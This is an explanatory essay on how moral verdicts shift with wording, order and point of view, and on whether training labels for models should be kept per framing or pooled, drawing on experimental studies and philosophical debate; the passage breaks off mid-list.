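# Labelling moral verdicts that change with framing: one label per framing or one pooled label

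## Moral verdicts that change with the framing, and two ways to label them

A framing effect is a difference in people's moral verdicts caused by how a situation is presented rather than by what happens in it. The presentation can vary in its wording, in the scenarios people judge beforehand, or in the character whose part the reader takes. Psychologists have measured these effects since the 1980s, and philosophers argue over what they imply about the trustworthiness of moral intuition. The effects also matter when training a computer model on human moral verdicts. The builder of the training data shows a situation to a number of respondents, records what share call the act permissible and what share call it wrong, and gives the model those shares to imitate. If the shares change with the framing, the builder has to either keep a separate set for each framing or average them.

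A *case* is a moral situation, apart from how it is presented. A *framing* is a particular wording, order of presentation or narrative point of view used to present a case. A *version* is one case in one framing, which is what a respondent or a model reads. The *verdict distribution* of a version is the share of respondents giving each verdict, for example 70% "permissible" and 30% "wrong". The *framing gap* between two versions is the difference in the share giving a certain verdict. If 70% say "permissible" to one version and 30% to the other, the gap is 40 percentage points.

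### Wording

Much of the evidence comes from variants of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone throws a switch that sends it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996), in *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, gave people hypothetical dilemmas in which one set of individuals or another had to die. Half the participants read the options in terms of killing and half in terms of saving, with identical outcomes. The wording strongly influenced their choices. *Moral judgment reloaded*, a later paper that tried to build a cleaner set of dilemmas, reports that "kill" inclined people towards doing nothing and "save" towards acting. To address this, it used both words in the description of the proposed action and neither in the question.

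The standard example with percentages is the disease problem that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981, which *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) sets out in full. Respondents imagine a disease that will probably kill 600 people and choose between two programmes. One group reads that Program A will save 200 people, while Program B offers a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The other group reads that 400 people will die under Program C, while Program D offers a one-third chance that nobody dies and a two-thirds chance that all 600 do. A and C are the same programme, since saving 200 out of 600 means losing 400. Yet 72% favoured A and 22% favoured C, a framing gap of 50 percentage points.

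That gap may not be one in *moral* verdicts, because the question asks which programme people favour, not which one is right. In *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, Demaree-Cotton (2014) leaves both this experiment and the kill-and-save one out of a table of framing results because choosing a course of action differs from assessing its moral status, and people may process the two questions differently. The distinction matters to anyone building a dataset of moral verdicts, since the largest gaps in the literature may come from a slightly different question. Wording seems to matter in trolley cases too. *Framing Effect in the Trolley Problem and Footbridge Dilemma* describes an experiment in which 591 undergraduates read positive, neutral or negative wordings, and their judgments differed as a result.

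One famous experiment is a poor guide to the usual size of the framing effect. McDonald and colleagues gathered 109 articles, with 146 experiments and 49,564 participants, that compared a description in terms of gains with an equivalent one in terms of losses. They expressed each result as Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation of the answers. In experiments where each person saw only one version (a between-subjects design), the average was d = 0.50 (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.57), which is a moderate effect by convention.

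The published figure is probably too high. The collection had few small studies with small effects, and a suspicious number of results lay along the threshold of statistical significance. McDonald and colleagues corrected for this with trim-and-fill, which estimates the studies missing from a lopsided literature and adds them back. It added 93 studies, and the average fell to d = 0.22, with an interval from 0.16 to 0.28.

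Both numbers can be roughly converted into a gap between framings in the percentage of people who say "permissible". This assumes that respondents' leanings towards "permissible" follow a bell curve and that people give that answer when their leaning passes a fixed point. For a case on which opinion divides evenly overall, d = 0.50 corresponds to a gap of about 20 percentage points and d = 0.22 to about 9. Those are the sizes to expect from an ordinary change of wording, and a gap of 50 points is exceptional.

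Most of the effect sizes behind the average also come from versions of one story. Of those that McDonald and colleagues compared by type of scenario, 116 came from the original disease problem, 91 from adaptations of it, and about three dozen from everything else. The original problem gave a somewhat larger effect (0.55) than all the other scenarios together (0.46). Students and non-students did not differ significantly, and the effect was 0.50 in both online and in-person studies.

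### Order

People can also judge the same text differently depending on what they have just judged. Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2011), in *Order Effects in Moral Judgments*, gave 50 people at the University of Göttingen five related dilemmas about a runaway train that will kill three railway workers. In each, an employee called Karl can save them by an action that kills one innocent stranger. At one end of the series, in the dilemma called Standard, Karl throws a switch to divert the train. At the other end, in Push, he pushes a person from a bridge into its path. The three dilemmas in between share features with both, so each step along the series is small.

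Half the participants began with Standard and worked towards Push, and the other half went the opposite way. After each dilemma they rated from 1 to 6 whether Karl should act, and Wiegmann and colleagues counted ratings of 3 or below as disagreement. In Standard, 32% disagreed with throwing the switch when the dilemma came first and 68% when it came last. (One passage of the paper puts the majority in each order at 72%, but its results table and its count of individual answers both give 17 people out of 25, or 68%.) Disagreement in the middle dilemmas also shifted, by 28 to 40 percentage points. Disagreement in Push hardly changed, at 76% when it came last and 80% when it came first.

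So the influence ran in one direction only. Of the 25 people who started with Push, 20 rejected it, and only three of those 20 later approved of the switch. People who began by approving of the switch did not extend that approval to pushing. Wiegmann and colleagues suggest that people who forbid something look for a reason, such as a rule against killing the innocent, and then apply it to the cases that follow, whereas people who permit something seldom look for one. They acknowledge that their data could not test this, and stronger emotion at the thought of pushing someone would explain the pattern about as well.

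With only 25 people in each order, the percentages are imprecise. In a separate pilot, 20 students saw Standard on its own and 15% disagreed, compared with 32% of those who saw it first in the main experiment. Both groups answered before seeing any other dilemma, so most of that 17-point difference is probably chance. Other experiments find the same pattern, but with a smaller effect. Wiegmann and colleagues cite one by Lanteri, Chelini and Rizzello (2008), in which 94% called turning the trolley acceptable when that dilemma came first and 78% when it followed the footbridge dilemma. The figures for pushing were 46% and 48%. In that experiment, the footbridge dilemma came directly before the switch dilemma, with no intermediate steps to make the two look alike. Petrinovich and O'Neill, too, found that order mattered in a series built from a single kind of dilemma, but it had no major effect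 in two series that mixed different kinds.

Hiring experts does not solve the problem. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) tested professional philosophers and found that even high levels of academic expertise on the issues in question did not appear to reduce order or framing effects for the types of scenario they used.

### Point of view

Of these manipulations, changing who acts in the story, "you" or a named stranger, has the least settled effect. Feltz and Nadelhoffer (2008), in *The Actor–Observer Bias and Moral Intuitions*, argued that people hold others to different moral standards than themselves in the same situation. In their trolley switch experiment, according to the Experimental Philosophy Blog (2013), 43 undergraduates at Florida State University read a version in which "you" stand next to the switch, and 42 read one in which "John" does. The question was whether it is morally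 permissible to kill the one to save the five, even for someone who sees no obligation to do so. Among those who read "you", 65% said yes, compared with 90% of those who read "John".

Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013), in *Moral intuitions*, then put the same two versions to 49 professional philosophers and got the reverse. Among them, 89% said yes for "you" and 64% for "John". They found a similar reversal with a different story, in which a captain is about to execute twenty villagers and offers a visitor the chance to shoot one so that the rest go free. Among undergraduates, 19% thought "you" were obliged to shoot and 53% thought "Jim" was. Among philosophers, the figures were 36% and 9%.

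Effects that change sign between populations call for caution, especially here, because Schwitzgebel (2012) reported that he and Fiery Cushman found almost no effect in similar pilot studies. In a hostage story resembling the captain's offer, thousands of respondents without graduate degrees gave the same average rating, 4.3 on a seven-point scale, whether the protagonist was "you" or "Nancy". Philosophers averaged 3.9 and 4.2, with about 200 in each group, and the difference was not statistically significant. Several runaway-trolley cases also showed little difference. The pilots differed in many ways from the experiments that found an effect (internet respondents against paper questionnaires, a rating scale against yes or no, different details in the story), and Schwitzgebel could not say which differences mattered. Still, the pilots were far larger than those experiments. A 25-point gap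 between "you" and "John" is best read as one group of students' response to one text, not as a constant that a data builder could apply to other cases.

Demaree-Cotton doubts that swapping "John" for "you" is only a change of framing, because readers know things about their own motives and abilities that they do not know about John's.

### From percentages to training targets

These percentages describe groups, so they don't show exactly how many individuals would change their verdict. A gap of 25 points between 65% and 90% means that at least a quarter of people would have answered differently if they had read the other version. The share could be as high as 45% if some people would have switched in each direction. For this reason, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, argue that experiments which show each person one version cannot establish the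 extent of framing effects on their own, and they ran a study that put different framings to the same people. The distinction between group and individual effects matters a good deal in the philosophical dispute about whether an individual's intuitions are reliable. But a verdict distribution describes a group, so experiments that show each person one version provide the data needed for a label.

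When a verdict distribution serves as the target in training, it is a *soft label*. A hard label would record a single answer, for instance the majority's, and would treat a 51% majority and a 99% majority alike. A soft label keeps the split. To train on it, the builder needs a measure of how far the model's predicted split lies from the recorded one, and the usual choice is cross-entropy. If q(v) is the recorded share of verdict v and m(v) is the probability that the model assigns to it, then

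H(q, m) = − Σ_v q(v) log m(v)

where the sum runs over the possible verdicts. Training adjusts the model so as to make this number small, on average, over all the examples.

Suppose that 70% of respondents said "permissible". With natural logarithms, a model that predicts 90% has a cross-entropy of 0.765, one that predicts 50% has 0.693, and one that predicts 70% has 0.611. No other prediction does better than 70%. If q is the recorded share and m is the predicted share, the cross-entropy for two verdicts is −q log m − (1 − q) log(1 − m), and its slope with respect to m is −q/m + (1 − q)/(1 − m). The slope is negative when m is below q, zero when they are equal, and positive when m is above q, so the cross-entropy is lowest at m = q. For any number of verdicts, cross-entropy equals a fixed amount, which depends only on how divided the respondents were, plus a penalty that is zero only when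 the prediction matches the recorded distribution. The minimum is therefore above zero when people disagree, and a model reaches it by reproducing their disagreement exactly.

The best prediction is the same if the builder feeds in the respondents' answers one at a time. Seven examples labelled "permissible" and three labelled "wrong", all attached to the same text, have the same average cross-entropy as one example with a soft label of 70% "permissible".

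Training minimises a model's average loss over all the texts it reads. A model flexible enough to give each text its own answer can minimise the loss on each one separately, so it ends up predicting the verdict distribution that goes with each input. This requires both a flexible model and enough data. A rigid model may treat two similar texts alike and predict a compromise between their labels. With too few respondents, a flexible model will learn the noise in their verdicts. If 70% of people would give a particular verdict, the share in a sample of 25 will typically be off by about 9 percentage points.

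### Two formats for the same verdicts

Let x stand for the case, f for the framing and v for the verdict. The most direct thing to store is p(v|x,f), the probability of a verdict given both the case and the framing. This is a *frame-conditional label*, and a case has as many of them as it has versions. The alternative is to store one distribution for the whole case:

p(v|x) = Σ_f w(f) p(v|x,f)

Here w(f) is the weight of framing f, and the weights add up to 1. The result is a *pooled label*. Statisticians say the formula *marginalizes* over framings.

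For the students who judged the trolley switch, the frame-conditional labels are 65% "permissible" for the version with "you" and 90% for the version with "John". With equal weights, the pooled label is 77.5%, which matches neither group. Pooling can also weight the versions unequally without anyone choosing to do so. In one hypothetical case, 300 people read a version in which 70% of them find the act permissible, and 100 people read another in which 30% do. If the builder counts all 400 answers together, the pooled label is 60%, rather than the 50% that equal weights would give, because the first version has three times the weight.

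In both formats, the model's input is a particular version of a case. Frame-conditional labels can give two versions different targets, so the model learns to answer each one as its own readers did. With a pooled label, the versions share a target and the model learns to give the same answer to both. For an order effect, the version has to include the preceding dilemmas, because the text of the final dilemma is identical in both orders and the model could not otherwise tell the orders apart.

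Three invented cases show what is at stake. Each has two versions with equal weight.

In case A, a ship's officer seals a flooding compartment. Both versions state that five sailors live and one dies, but the first describes this as saving the five and the second as killing the one. In case B, a woman breaks a promise to a friend to take an extra shift, and the two versions differ slightly in wording. In case C, a man takes a stranger's car without asking to drive an injured child to hospital. The second version adds that an ambulance had already arrived.

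| Case | "Permissible", version 1 | "Permissible", version 2 | Pooled label | What differs between the versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 30% | 50% | Only the wording |
| B | 50% | 50% | 50% | Only the wording |
| C | 70% | 30% | 50% | Version 2 conveys a morally relevant fact |

The 40-point gaps in A and C are twice the published average for wording effects and more than four times the corrected average. They are close to the 36-point order effect that Wiegmann and colleagues found, where agreement with throwing the switch was 68% in one sequence and 32% in the other, which also averages to 50%.

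All three cases have the same pooled label, although opinion on B divides evenly in both versions and opinion on A and C swings from one side to the other. Frame-conditional labels separate B from the other two, but they are identical for A and C. Most people would want a model to change its verdict on the borrowed car once it learns of the ambulance, but far fewer would want it to change its verdict on the officer because the wording was "kill" instead of "save". Since the verdicts are the same in both cases, a builder would have to record something else for a model to learn the difference.

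## Deciding whether two versions differ in framing or in substance

A *relevance judgment* separates case A from case C. It is a recorded decision on whether the difference between two versions should affect the verdict, and it can be *irrelevant*, *relevant* or *disputed*. The usual starting point is *description invariance*, the principle that equivalent descriptions of the same options should receive the same judgment.

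### The argument from description invariance

Many researchers on decision-making treat the principle as beyond dispute. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, do dispute it, and they set out what it takes for granted. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The two versions are equivalent descriptions of one situation.
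2. For that situation, one answer is best.
3. So anyone who answers the two versions differently has given at least one answer that is not the best.

The 40-point gap in case A means at least 40% of people would have answered differently under the other wording. If the argument is sound, each of them is mistaken under one of the wordings, but we cannot tell from the argument which one.

McKenzie and colleagues think both premises often fail. They write mainly about choices, where the best answer is the one that best serves a person's own values. For moral verdicts, the best answer would be the one that the moral reasons best support. With that substitution, the argument and the objections to it also apply to labels.

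### Equivalent wordings can carry different information

Two statements are logically equivalent if each entails the other, as "85% of patients survive" and "15% of patients die" do. Sher and McKenzie (2006) argued in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames* that logical equivalence is not enough. The first premise requires *information equivalence*, which holds when a reader can infer nothing relevant to the choice from the speaker's choice of description. If a reader can infer something relevant, the wording leaks information.

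In one experiment, participants had a full cup and an empty one, and poured water from one into the other until both held the same amount. They were then asked to place either "a half-empty cup" or "a half-full cup" at the edge of the table. Those asked for the half-empty cup were more likely to pick the one that had started full. People tend to call a cup half empty when it used to hold more, so the phrase is evidence about the cup's past.

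Wording can also be evidence of the speaker's opinion. Sher and McKenzie described either an impressive or an unimpressive research team to participants and asked them to report its record to a manager. Participants who read about the impressive team were more likely to report how many projects succeeded than how many failed. A manager who is told that 30 of 50 projects succeeded therefore has more reason to think well of the team than one who is told that 20 of 50 failed, and can sensibly give it a larger budget.

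These results show that people can draw such inferences, but not that the inferences cause framing effects. McKenzie and colleagues support the causal claim with two experiments by Leong and colleagues (2017) about a basketball player who either "made 40%" of his shots or "missed 60%". Readers valued the player more highly under "made". A separate group estimated what a typical player achieves, and they guessed lower after reading "made". A third group read the full record, 40% made and 60% missed, along with one of those estimates. Those given the lower estimate valued the player more highly, even though everyone in this group had read both halves of the record. In the other experiment, people who knew a lot about basketball showed a much smaller effect, presumably because they already knew what was typical. The same people were as susceptible as anyone to the wording of a medical scenario.

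The wording of a moral case can convey unstated information in the same way. "The officer killed a sailor" may suggest that the sailor would otherwise have lived, or that the officer wanted him dead. In *Framing provides reasons*, Levy (2022) regards framing as a kind of implicit testimony, which a rational person should respond to.

If a dataset assigns wordings to respondents at random, the wording carries no information about the case, even if respondents habitually infer something from it. But a user who later describes a dilemma to the model will have chosen the words for some reason. A builder should therefore judge whether a difference in wording is relevant by the facts the versions are meant to share. If a wording suggests another fact that ought to count, the builder should state that fact explicitly in a separate version.

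Leakage does not explain every framing effect. In the disease problem, both programmes are described in terms of lives saved or both in terms of deaths, so the wording would have to leak information that favours one programme over the other. McKenzie and colleagues know of no study showing that it does. Other researchers doubt that the descriptions in that problem are equivalent. Kühberger (1995) found that the effect disappeared when the description of the certain option was complete ("200 people will be saved and 400 people will not be saved"). Mandel (2022) argues in *Framing, equivalence, and rational inference* that experimenters often assume equivalence, and that a framing effect shows nothing about human rationality when that assumption is false.

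### Sometimes no answer is best

The second premise depends on an assumption called *completeness*. A person's ranking is complete if, for any two options, one is better by that person's values or the two are exactly equal. Exact equality is rare and fragile, because the slightest improvement to either option breaks the tie. With a complete ranking, then, there is nearly always a single best option. (The disease problem may be an exception. Both programmes save 200 people on average, so a person who cares only about the average is exactly indifferent.)

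McKenzie and colleagues see no reason why a rational person's values should be so precise. Suppose somebody scores options on two qualities and thinks the first matters between two and three times as much as the second, but has not settled on an exact figure. An option with scores (x, y) is then worth wx + y, where w is between 2 and 3. The option (5, 5) is better than (4, 6) because the difference in value, w − 1, is positive for every weight in that range. But the difference between (5, 5) and (4, 7.5) is w − 2.5, which is negative for some weights and positive for others, so this person's values do not rank the two options. A small improvement does not change this, since raising 7.5 to 7.6 makes the difference w − 2.6, which can still be negative or positive.

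A respondent to case A could be in a similar position, caring about both the number of survivors and not killing, without a fixed rate for trading one against the other. Sher and McKenzie, in *Incomplete Preferences and Rational Framing Effects* (2022), distinguish this imprecision from conflict between values. Their example of conflict is Jean-Paul Sartre's student, torn between supporting his mother and leaving to fight the Nazis. He accepts his duties as a son and as a citizen but has no higher principle to decide between them. If his answer depends on whether the choice is described as abandoning his mother or as resisting the Nazis, neither answer need be a mistake.

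A person whose values leave two answers open may give either, but that doesn't make the wording relevant, because the wording gives them no reason to answer the two versions differently. A builder can therefore enter "irrelevant" for a pair of versions without implying that any respondent made an error. If one version leaks relevant information, however, a change of verdict can be correct.

### Can a known redescription be a reason?

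Bermúdez (2022), in *Rational Framing Effects*, defends a bolder claim, that people can rationally value the same outcome differently under two descriptions even when they know it is the same outcome. In Aeschylus's play, the Greek king Agamemnon must sacrifice his daughter to the goddess Artemis or fail his fleet. He prefers following Artemis's will to failing the fleet, and he prefers failing the fleet to murdering his daughter, although he knows that following Artemis's will and murdering his daughter are the same act. If o is the outcome, F₁ and F₂ are two ways of framing it, and A is the alternative, then his preferences are

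F₁(o) ≻ A ≻ F₂(o)

where ≻ means "is preferred to". This looks like a circle, with o ranked above itself. Bermúdez calls it *quasi-cyclical* instead, on the grounds that people prefer outcomes as framed, never bare outcomes. Different frames bring different reasons into view, and a person who faces a complicated choice ought to respond to all of them. On this account, the divided preferences are rational because the process that produced them was. He does not extend this defence to the disease problem, where he thinks people typically fail to notice that the descriptions match.

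In a commentary on this claim, *Defining preferences over framed outcomes does not secure agents' rationality*, Fisher (2022) objects that people in Agamemnon's position know that both frames describe the same underlying outcome, so it is hard to maintain that their preferences concern only the framed versions. In another commentary, Weisel and Zultan (2022) argue more simply that Bermúdez confuses preferences over outcomes with preferences over aspects of outcomes. On their account, Agamemnon faces an ordinary trade-off, because he welcomes one aspect of the sacrifice and is horrified by another.

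For labelling, the objection about aspects is the most damaging, because both aspects are present whichever description a reader gets. Sher and McKenzie (2022) support the same conclusion by distinguishing descriptive frames, the texts people are given, from conceptual frames, their own ways of seeing the problem. The reasoner whom Bermúdez admires can hold several conceptual frames in mind at once. That reasoner would have the same reasons available after reading either text, and so would have no reason to let the verdict depend on the text. Bermúdez therefore gives a good argument for considering a case under several descriptions, but only a weak one for teaching a model to give each description its own verdict.

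Żuradzki (2022), in *Rational framing effects and morally valid reasons*, thinks that Bermúdez concedes too much and that moral reasons may justify the usual answers even to the disease problem. One is fairness, since under the risky programme everybody lives or everybody dies. Another is the difference between doing and allowing harm. The word "saved" suggests that the 600 are already doomed and that the certain programme rescues 200 of them, while "die" suggests that they are alive and that the certain programme harms 400.

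Fairness cannot explain the reversal by itself, because it favours the risky programme under both wordings. The distinction between doing and allowing harm could explain it, but the ratings Żuradzki reports give this little support. Participants who had seen all four descriptions did not differ significantly over which programmes would "harm" or "kill" many people. In one study, 164 participants rated the same risky programme as fairer when it was described in terms of people saved rather than people dying, so their sense of fairness seems to have changed with the wording too.

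Sirgiovanni (2022), in *The ecological benefits of being irrationally moral*, observes that trolley dilemmas reach identical outcomes through actions that are not morally identical. Throwing a switch and pushing a man off a bridge both leave one person dead and five alive, but they are separate cases, so a person who judges them differently has not violated description invariance. Two texts are versions of one case only if they share the act and its circumstances as well as the number of deaths.

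### Asking what readers infer

The most useful practical test is whether one version lets readers infer a fact that the other does not. In *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) built such a test for sentences like "Girls are just as good as boys at math", which makes boys the standard of comparison. They told participants about a journalist who privately believes a stereotype about two fictional peoples. In some questions participants picked the sentence the journalist would write, and in others they read a sentence and inferred the belief. Participants also read a report on school mathematics that used one sex as the standard, then said which sex was naturally more skilled. Those who chose the standard scored 80% on the inference test, and those who chose the other sex scored 70%. Participants who were better at drawing these inferences were therefore somewhat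 more likely to show the framing effect.

A builder can adapt the method by giving each version to a separate group and asking about the facts instead of the verdict, such as whether the sailor could have escaped or whether the officer wanted him to die. If the answers differ, the builder can write the missing fact into both versions and collect the verdicts again. If the gap in verdicts closes, differing assumptions about that fact probably caused it.

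But not every inference deserves weight. The mathematics report described girls and boys as performing equally well, so its wording revealed at most a belief of the writer's. About 70% of participants named the comparison sentences as the main influence on their answer, and they showed a weaker framing effect than the rest. In a further experiment with groups that had no such reputation, the effect was no weaker among participants who named the sentences. Holmes and colleagues conclude that people do not always accept what they infer. A builder who finds that a version suggests something new therefore still has to decide whether it is a fact about the case and whether it bears on the verdict, which is a moral judgment that a reading test cannot settle.

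### Asking whether the difference should count

Another option is to show people both versions and ask whether they differ enough to justify different choices. Kahneman and Tversky eventually favoured leaving this judgement to the decision maker. They also reported that people who had answered inconsistently wished they had been consistent, but published no data on this, as McKenzie and colleagues point out. Frisch (1993) did publish data, finding that among participants who had answered the two versions of the disease problem differently, 69% in one experiment and 47% in another said afterwards that the versions should be treated the same.

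McKenzie and colleagues add three experiments. In one, a doctor could tell a patient either that a treatment cures 80% of people or that 20% remain sick. Just over half of participants thought it was in the patient's interest to be influenced by the doctor's choice of words. Reading an argument for description invariance, an argument about information leakage, or both made no significant difference.

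In another experiment, people rated how lean some minced beef was, once when the label read "85% lean" and once when it read "15% fat". Their ratings differed in 45% of cases. After seeing the labels side by side, only 15% of participants changed a rating. Participants then judged how reasonable it was to rate the beef differently, on an 11-point scale with a midpoint of 6. Those who had rated it differently averaged 6.4, and those who had not averaged 3.3. After participants were given arguments on both sides, the averages rose to 6.6 and 4.4, so support for rating the beef the same under both labels (description invariance) fell slightly.

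The last experiment used a modified disease problem and reported results only for the 53% of participants who passed a difficult comprehension question. The certain programme was chosen by 71% when the wording described gains and by 55% when it described losses, and about 20% of participants switched between wordings. On a scale from −3 to 3, the switchers rated giving different answers to the two wordings as fairly reasonable (1.3), while everyone else was close to neutral (0.1). Arguments again had little effect.

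These findings are evidence against the idea that people disown framing effects as soon as they notice them, but they do not show that the effects are justified. People who have just given two answers have a motive to defend them, though they may also have seen a reason that others missed. A builder can reduce this bias by asking people who have judged neither version and do not know the size of the gap. Their reasons matter more than how many of them take each side. "The second doctor sounds worried" points to an inference that the builder can check, whereas "it sounds worse" only repeats the effect.

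### Seeing whether the gap survives reflection

A difference in verdicts that survives careful thought may still be a bias rather than a response to a good reason. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, tested the effect of careful thought on 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Half of each group were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and had to wait 15 seconds before answering. The instructions had some effect, since the median time spent on the first trolley case doubled from 49 to 98 seconds.

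Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no sign that enforced reflection reduced the effects of wording or order on people's answers. In a disease or nuclear scenario, 79% of philosophers chose the risky programme when the wording was about deaths, compared with 32% when it was about lives saved. Among non-philosophers, the figures were 83% and 43%. On a seven-point scale of moral badness, throwing the trolley switch averaged 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it followed a case of pushing or dropping someone. Neither expertise nor a stable prior opinion on the issues made a difference to these effects.

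Schwitzgebel and Cushman acknowledge that the experts might have been responding to something relevant. Mandel had earlier suggested, for example, that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200". If the experts did so, the wording should have had the same effect in both scenarios. Instead, answers to the second scenario shifted towards those that people gave under the opposite wording. Experts should also have known that the numbers were meant to be exact. Both points count against Mandel's explanation, but other rational explanations remain possible.

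A gap between verdicts that persists after reflection doesn't show whether two versions differ in framing or in substance, because good reasons and stubborn biases both persist. The gap in case C should persist however long people think about it, since the ambulance makes a real difference. But in the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length still look unequal to people who have measured them. Kahneman and Tversky compared framing effects to perceptual illusions for this reason.

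A gap that disappears is also ambiguous, because people who see both versions may repeat their first answer just to be consistent. In the trolley experiment, 24% of respondents rated pushing and switching as equally bad when the switch came first, and 45% did when pushing came first, so consistency can itself depend on the order. Reflection may prompt people to state reasons that a builder can examine, but the size of the remaining gap is poor evidence of whether the versions differ in substance.

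### Judging cases A and C

The text of Case A needs to be checked first. A reader of "saving five" may suppose all six sailors were doomed, while a reader of "killing one" may suppose the sixth was safe until the officer acted. Many people think that difference matters morally. The builder should state in both versions what would have happened to the sixth sailor if the compartment had stayed open, and confirm that both groups of readers understand the same facts. If they do, the entry is "irrelevant", even if a 40-point gap remains and some respondents defend it. The deaths, the rescue and the officer's act are the same in both versions, and "kill" only draws attention to one of them.

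Case C is easier because the ambulance's arrival is a new fact, so the two versions are not equivalent and description invariance does not apply to them. The fact also bears on the verdict, because the man's excuse for taking a stranger's car was that the child had no other way to reach hospital. The entry is therefore "relevant", which allows the verdict to change but does not show that a change of 40 points is right.

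### A disputed change of point of view

The story of the captain and the twenty villagers is harder to classify. Undergraduates and philosophers leaned opposite ways on whether "you" or "Jim" had to shoot. There is a strong argument for calling the change of person "irrelevant", because the threat, the offer and the number of lives are the same, and if two people are alike in every way that matters, one cannot have a duty that the other lacks. Schwitzgebel and Cushman describe such differences in judgment as biases.

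However, as Demaree-Cotton pointed out, readers know more about themselves than about a stranger. Someone who is sure they can't pull the trigger could reasonably deny having a duty to do it and still think that Jim has one. The reversal between undergraduates and philosophers does not rule out this explanation, because the two groups may believe different things about themselves.

Asking readers how confident they are that the protagonist could shoot would show whether the versions differ on this point, and a builder could then add a sentence saying that the protagonist is able to. But no added sentence can remove everything readers know about themselves, and people disagree about how much of that knowledge should count. The builder should therefore label the pair "disputed" and record both the disagreement over self-knowledge as the reason and the question that respondents answered. Doubts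 about ability bear directly on whether someone is *obliged* to shoot and much less on whether it would be *permissible*, so the same pair could be disputed for one question and irrelevant for the other.

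## Collecting and storing the verdicts

It makes sense to store every verdict individually, whichever kind of label the model will train on, because a builder may want to revise a relevance judgment long after collection ends. The builder can easily average separate verdicts later, but can't recover the 70% and 30% for case A from the pooled label of 50% alone.

### Random assignment and the record

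For each case, a computer assigns every respondent to a version at random. The groups then differ only by chance in age, temperament and moral outlook, so a gap between them too large to be chance must come from the versions. Showing "you" to students and "John" to philosophers would not work, because those two populations leaned opposite ways on the same texts. The builder should also record who receives a version but leaves without answering. If squeamish respondents leave because of the word "killing", those who stay are no longer comparable with the readers of "saving".

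Each verdict gets its own row, with seven fields:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Case | A (flooding compartment) |
| Exact text | The full "saving five" text, as the respondent saw it |
| Preceding cases | Case C, version 2, then case B, version 1 |
| Point of view | Third person ("the officer") |
| Question form | "Was this permissible?", two buttons, "permissible" on the left |
| Respondent code | R0417 |
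| Verdict | Permissible |

The exact text of a dilemma matters because a small edit can turn it into a different case. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) describes an experiment on 20 dilemmas in which every trial carries a hash of the story. A hash is a short code computed from the text, and it changes if even one character changes. Nineteen stories match their source exactly, so they can be compared with human verdicts from earlier research. In the other story, the researchers changed an omission into an active decision and attached no human verdicts.

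Each verdict's record should list, in order, the versions of the cases the respondent judged before it. When respondents judge several cases in random order, the share who call case A permissible is an average over the different sequences that preceded it. With the sequence recorded, a builder can separate those verdicts, for instance by counting only the people who judged case A first.

In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) explain why the respondent code is worth keeping. They treat a label as a measurement that varies because some items are hard, some people are consistently stricter than others, and anyone can have a lapse of attention. On subjective questions, people may also have different settled views of the right answer. A code that links one person's answers lets a builder distinguish a strict respondent from a case that most people condemn, and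 prevents the builder from treating 20 answers by one person as answers from 20 people. Separating lapses from settled views also requires some respondents to judge the same version twice.

### Online posts

New verdicts are expensive to collect, but the internet forum r/AmItheAsshole has a large supply of free ones. People there describe a conflict in their own lives, and readers decide whether the narrator was at fault. However, the narrator supplies both the facts and the framing, and the framing tends to vary with the facts.

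*The blame game* (2023) compares the wording of online posts with readers' verdicts. The odds of blame were nearly twice as high when narrators cast themselves as the person acting (odds ratio 1.93), and about three times as high when the language was negative (3.18). Such wording may put readers off, but it may also reflect the events described, because people who have behaved badly have more actions of their own to report and their stories may be more unpleasant to tell.

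Readers can condemn defensive posts more often than others even when the framing doesn't affect their judgment. Suppose 100 narrators were at fault and 100 were not, and that 70 of the guilty and 30 of the innocent wrote defensively. Readers who ignore the wording and always judge the facts correctly will condemn 70% of the defensive posts and 30% of the rest. This 40-point gap is as large as the one in case A.

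The readers choose which posts to answer, so they are not randomly assigned either. *Intergroup Bias Predicts Expressions of Social Judgment and Empathy* (2026) examines how verdicts on the forum depend on the relationship between poster and commenter, while controlling for other factors. These controls help, but they can adjust only for measured factors.

One response is to separate the facts of a post from the narrator's presentation. *BayesBench* (2026) does this with a coding scheme that has one category for what resulted from the conflict and another for the narrator's own explanation or defence. Its examples of excuses include "I didn't know she was that upset." If this is true, it is also a fact about what the narrator knew and bears on blame, so a builder who deleted it as framing would change the case.

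Rewriting works better because it varies one feature while keeping the conflict fixed. *Language Models Show a "Women-Are-Wonderful" Effect in Blame Attribution* (2026) starts from 11,270 posts and varies the gender of the people involved. Human annotators checked 100 of the rewritten posts and found 97.2% internally consistent. The study kept only posts on which at least 70% of readers agreed. This filter is sensible for isolating gender bias, but it would remove evenly divided cases such as B, the ones that most need a soft label.

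A rewrite can also change more than its author intended. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) includes instructions for turning a first-person post into a third-person story about "Person A" that keeps every material fact and adds none. They also replace the forum's usual question with "Did Person A act wrongly?", so the question changes along with the point of view. The change of question could matter, because *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) describes a post on which several models reversed their verdict when only the narrator's closing line changed. The rewriting instructions also suggest the phrase "Person A claims", which may make a reader doubt the story. Keeping the question constant and avoiding "claims" would help isolate the effect of point of view.

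The forum's original verdicts can't serve as labels for the rewritten posts or as a fair comparison for them. The builder needs new verdicts on every version, including the original, from respondents randomly assigned to versions.

### One version each, or all of them

Most researchers show each person one version. Among the articles McDonald and colleagues collected, 86 used this design and 19 showed people both versions. The one-version design, which the "you" and "John" experiment also used, can only give a range for how many people would change their verdict.

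Case A shows how wide the range can be. Sort the population into four groups by how they would answer the two versions:

- a share *a* would say "permissible" to both
- a share *b* would say it only to "saving"
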